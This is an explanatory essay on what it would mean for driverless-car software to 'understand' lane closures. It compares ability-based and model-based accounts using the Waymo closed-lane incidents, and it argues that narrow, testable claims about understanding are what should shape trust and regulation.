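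Companies have an easier way to see what happened inside a conventional driving system, because parts of it produce output that people can read. If the log records that the detector labelled a construction zone with high confidence and the planner drove in anyway, engineers can locate the fault without a probe.

### One safe case and one failure

The accounts of understanding also differ on what such evidence would prove. An example is the contrast between the car that waits for the second wave and follows the cones and the Waymo cars that drove between cones into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026, assuming that no human helped in either case.

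| Account | The car follows the cones | The cars enter the closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based | Part of what understanding closures consists in | Counts against understanding, whatever the cause |
| Model-based | Evidence of the right internal model, if a simpler rule would have failed | Depends on whether the cars recognised the closure |
| Either, plus the right causal history | Counts only if the ability comes from contact with real closures | As above, since a failure doesn't change the car's history |
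| Either, plus experience | No evidence of experience | No evidence of its absence |

Model-based and ability-based accounts of understanding disagree most clearly about the failure. Waymo's filing leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, ranked the hazards wrongly, or both. The difference is crucial on a model-based account, because a car that didn't recognise the zone lacked something that understanding requires. A car that recognised it and swerved in to avoid a lorry may have had an accurate model of the closure but ranked two dangers badly. On an ability-based account, both cars failed to do what someone who understands closures does.

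The model-based defence weakens as the failure is repeated. If a driver once swerved into a closed lane to avoid a crash, we would not conclude that the driver didn't know what cones were for. If it happened every month, we would begin to wonder whether the driver understood them, because knowledge that never guides action hardly counts as understanding.

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One judges by its internal representations, another by its test scores, a third by its training history, and the fourth by whether it has felt experience. Unless they say which account of understanding they are using, they talk past one another. An engineer with a detector log and a regulator with a list of incidents could have the same problem when discussing the closed lanes, even if they agreed on every fact.

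### Narrowing the claim

Many of these disputes become smaller when the claim is narrower. Chen and colleagues recommend adjusting the system or the target of understanding named in a claim until the claim matches the evidence. For example, "Driverless cars understand traffic" covers every company's software and everything that happens on a road, while a company could test the claim that "This version of the software understands marked lane closures on city streets."

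Narrow claims suit machines better than they suit people. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a program trained to recognise pedestrians has that skill, but we can't expect it to read the street signs around them. A human driver can't separate knowledge of pedestrians from other knowledge, so when a person handles one road closure well, we reasonably assume a great deal about what else they know. With a machine, each of those assumptions needs its own evidence.

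A critic may say that this makes the claim trivial. If we can narrow what the car is said to understand whenever it fails, we will end up claiming only that it understands the closures it has driven through correctly. By that standard, a lookup table understands its own entries. Buckner complains about people raising the standard for understanding after machines meet it, and narrowing the claim after a failure does the same thing in the machine's favour.

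The objection applies to claims that someone trims to fit the results, but not to a narrow claim that makes predictions. Saying that a car "understands marked lane closures" implies that it will cope with barrels instead of cones, a cone knocked over by a lorry, and a worker moving the line of cones as the car approaches, and that it will ignore a stack of cones on the back of a parked truck. Failure in any of these cases could prove the claim false, provided its author names the cases before the test.

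However, the target of understanding can only be narrowed so far. If understanding means grasping how things are connected, its target must contain connected things. A lane closure marked with cones does, because the cones change which lane traffic uses, who has priority and where pedestrians may be. A single orange cone in the middle of a picture has too little structure for "the car understands cones" to add anything to "the car detects cones".

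### What the word does to trust

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people ask whether a system understands, and not only what it does and how often, because the answer helps them decide whom to trust in new conditions. When we say that a pilot understands the aircraft, we mean that we can rely on the pilot in an emergency that nobody has rehearsed.

Saying that a car's software "understands" encourages people to trust it in cases that nobody has tested. Chen and colleagues warn that this trust may be misguided when it rests on inferences that are sound for people but not for machines. An officer who believes that driverless cars understand hand signals may stop one with a raised palm and then walk behind a bus, expecting the car to keep waiting as a human driver would. Waymo's recall on manual traffic control followed a collision that happened after something blocked the car's view of an officer.

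A self-driving system can be very reliable within its limits for reasons that have little to do with understanding. People who deny that the cars understand anything can easily overlook this and conclude that they can't be reliable. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets that researchers compared. Someone who refuses to ride in one because it lacks understanding, and drives home tired instead, is probably taking the greater risk.

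California requires Waymo's cars to reliably detect and respond to hazards before they can return to its freeways, which shows that a regulator can set a safety condition without using the word "understanding". The difficult part will be choosing the test scenes, because a car could pass tests on road closures like those in its training data and still enter one that looks different.
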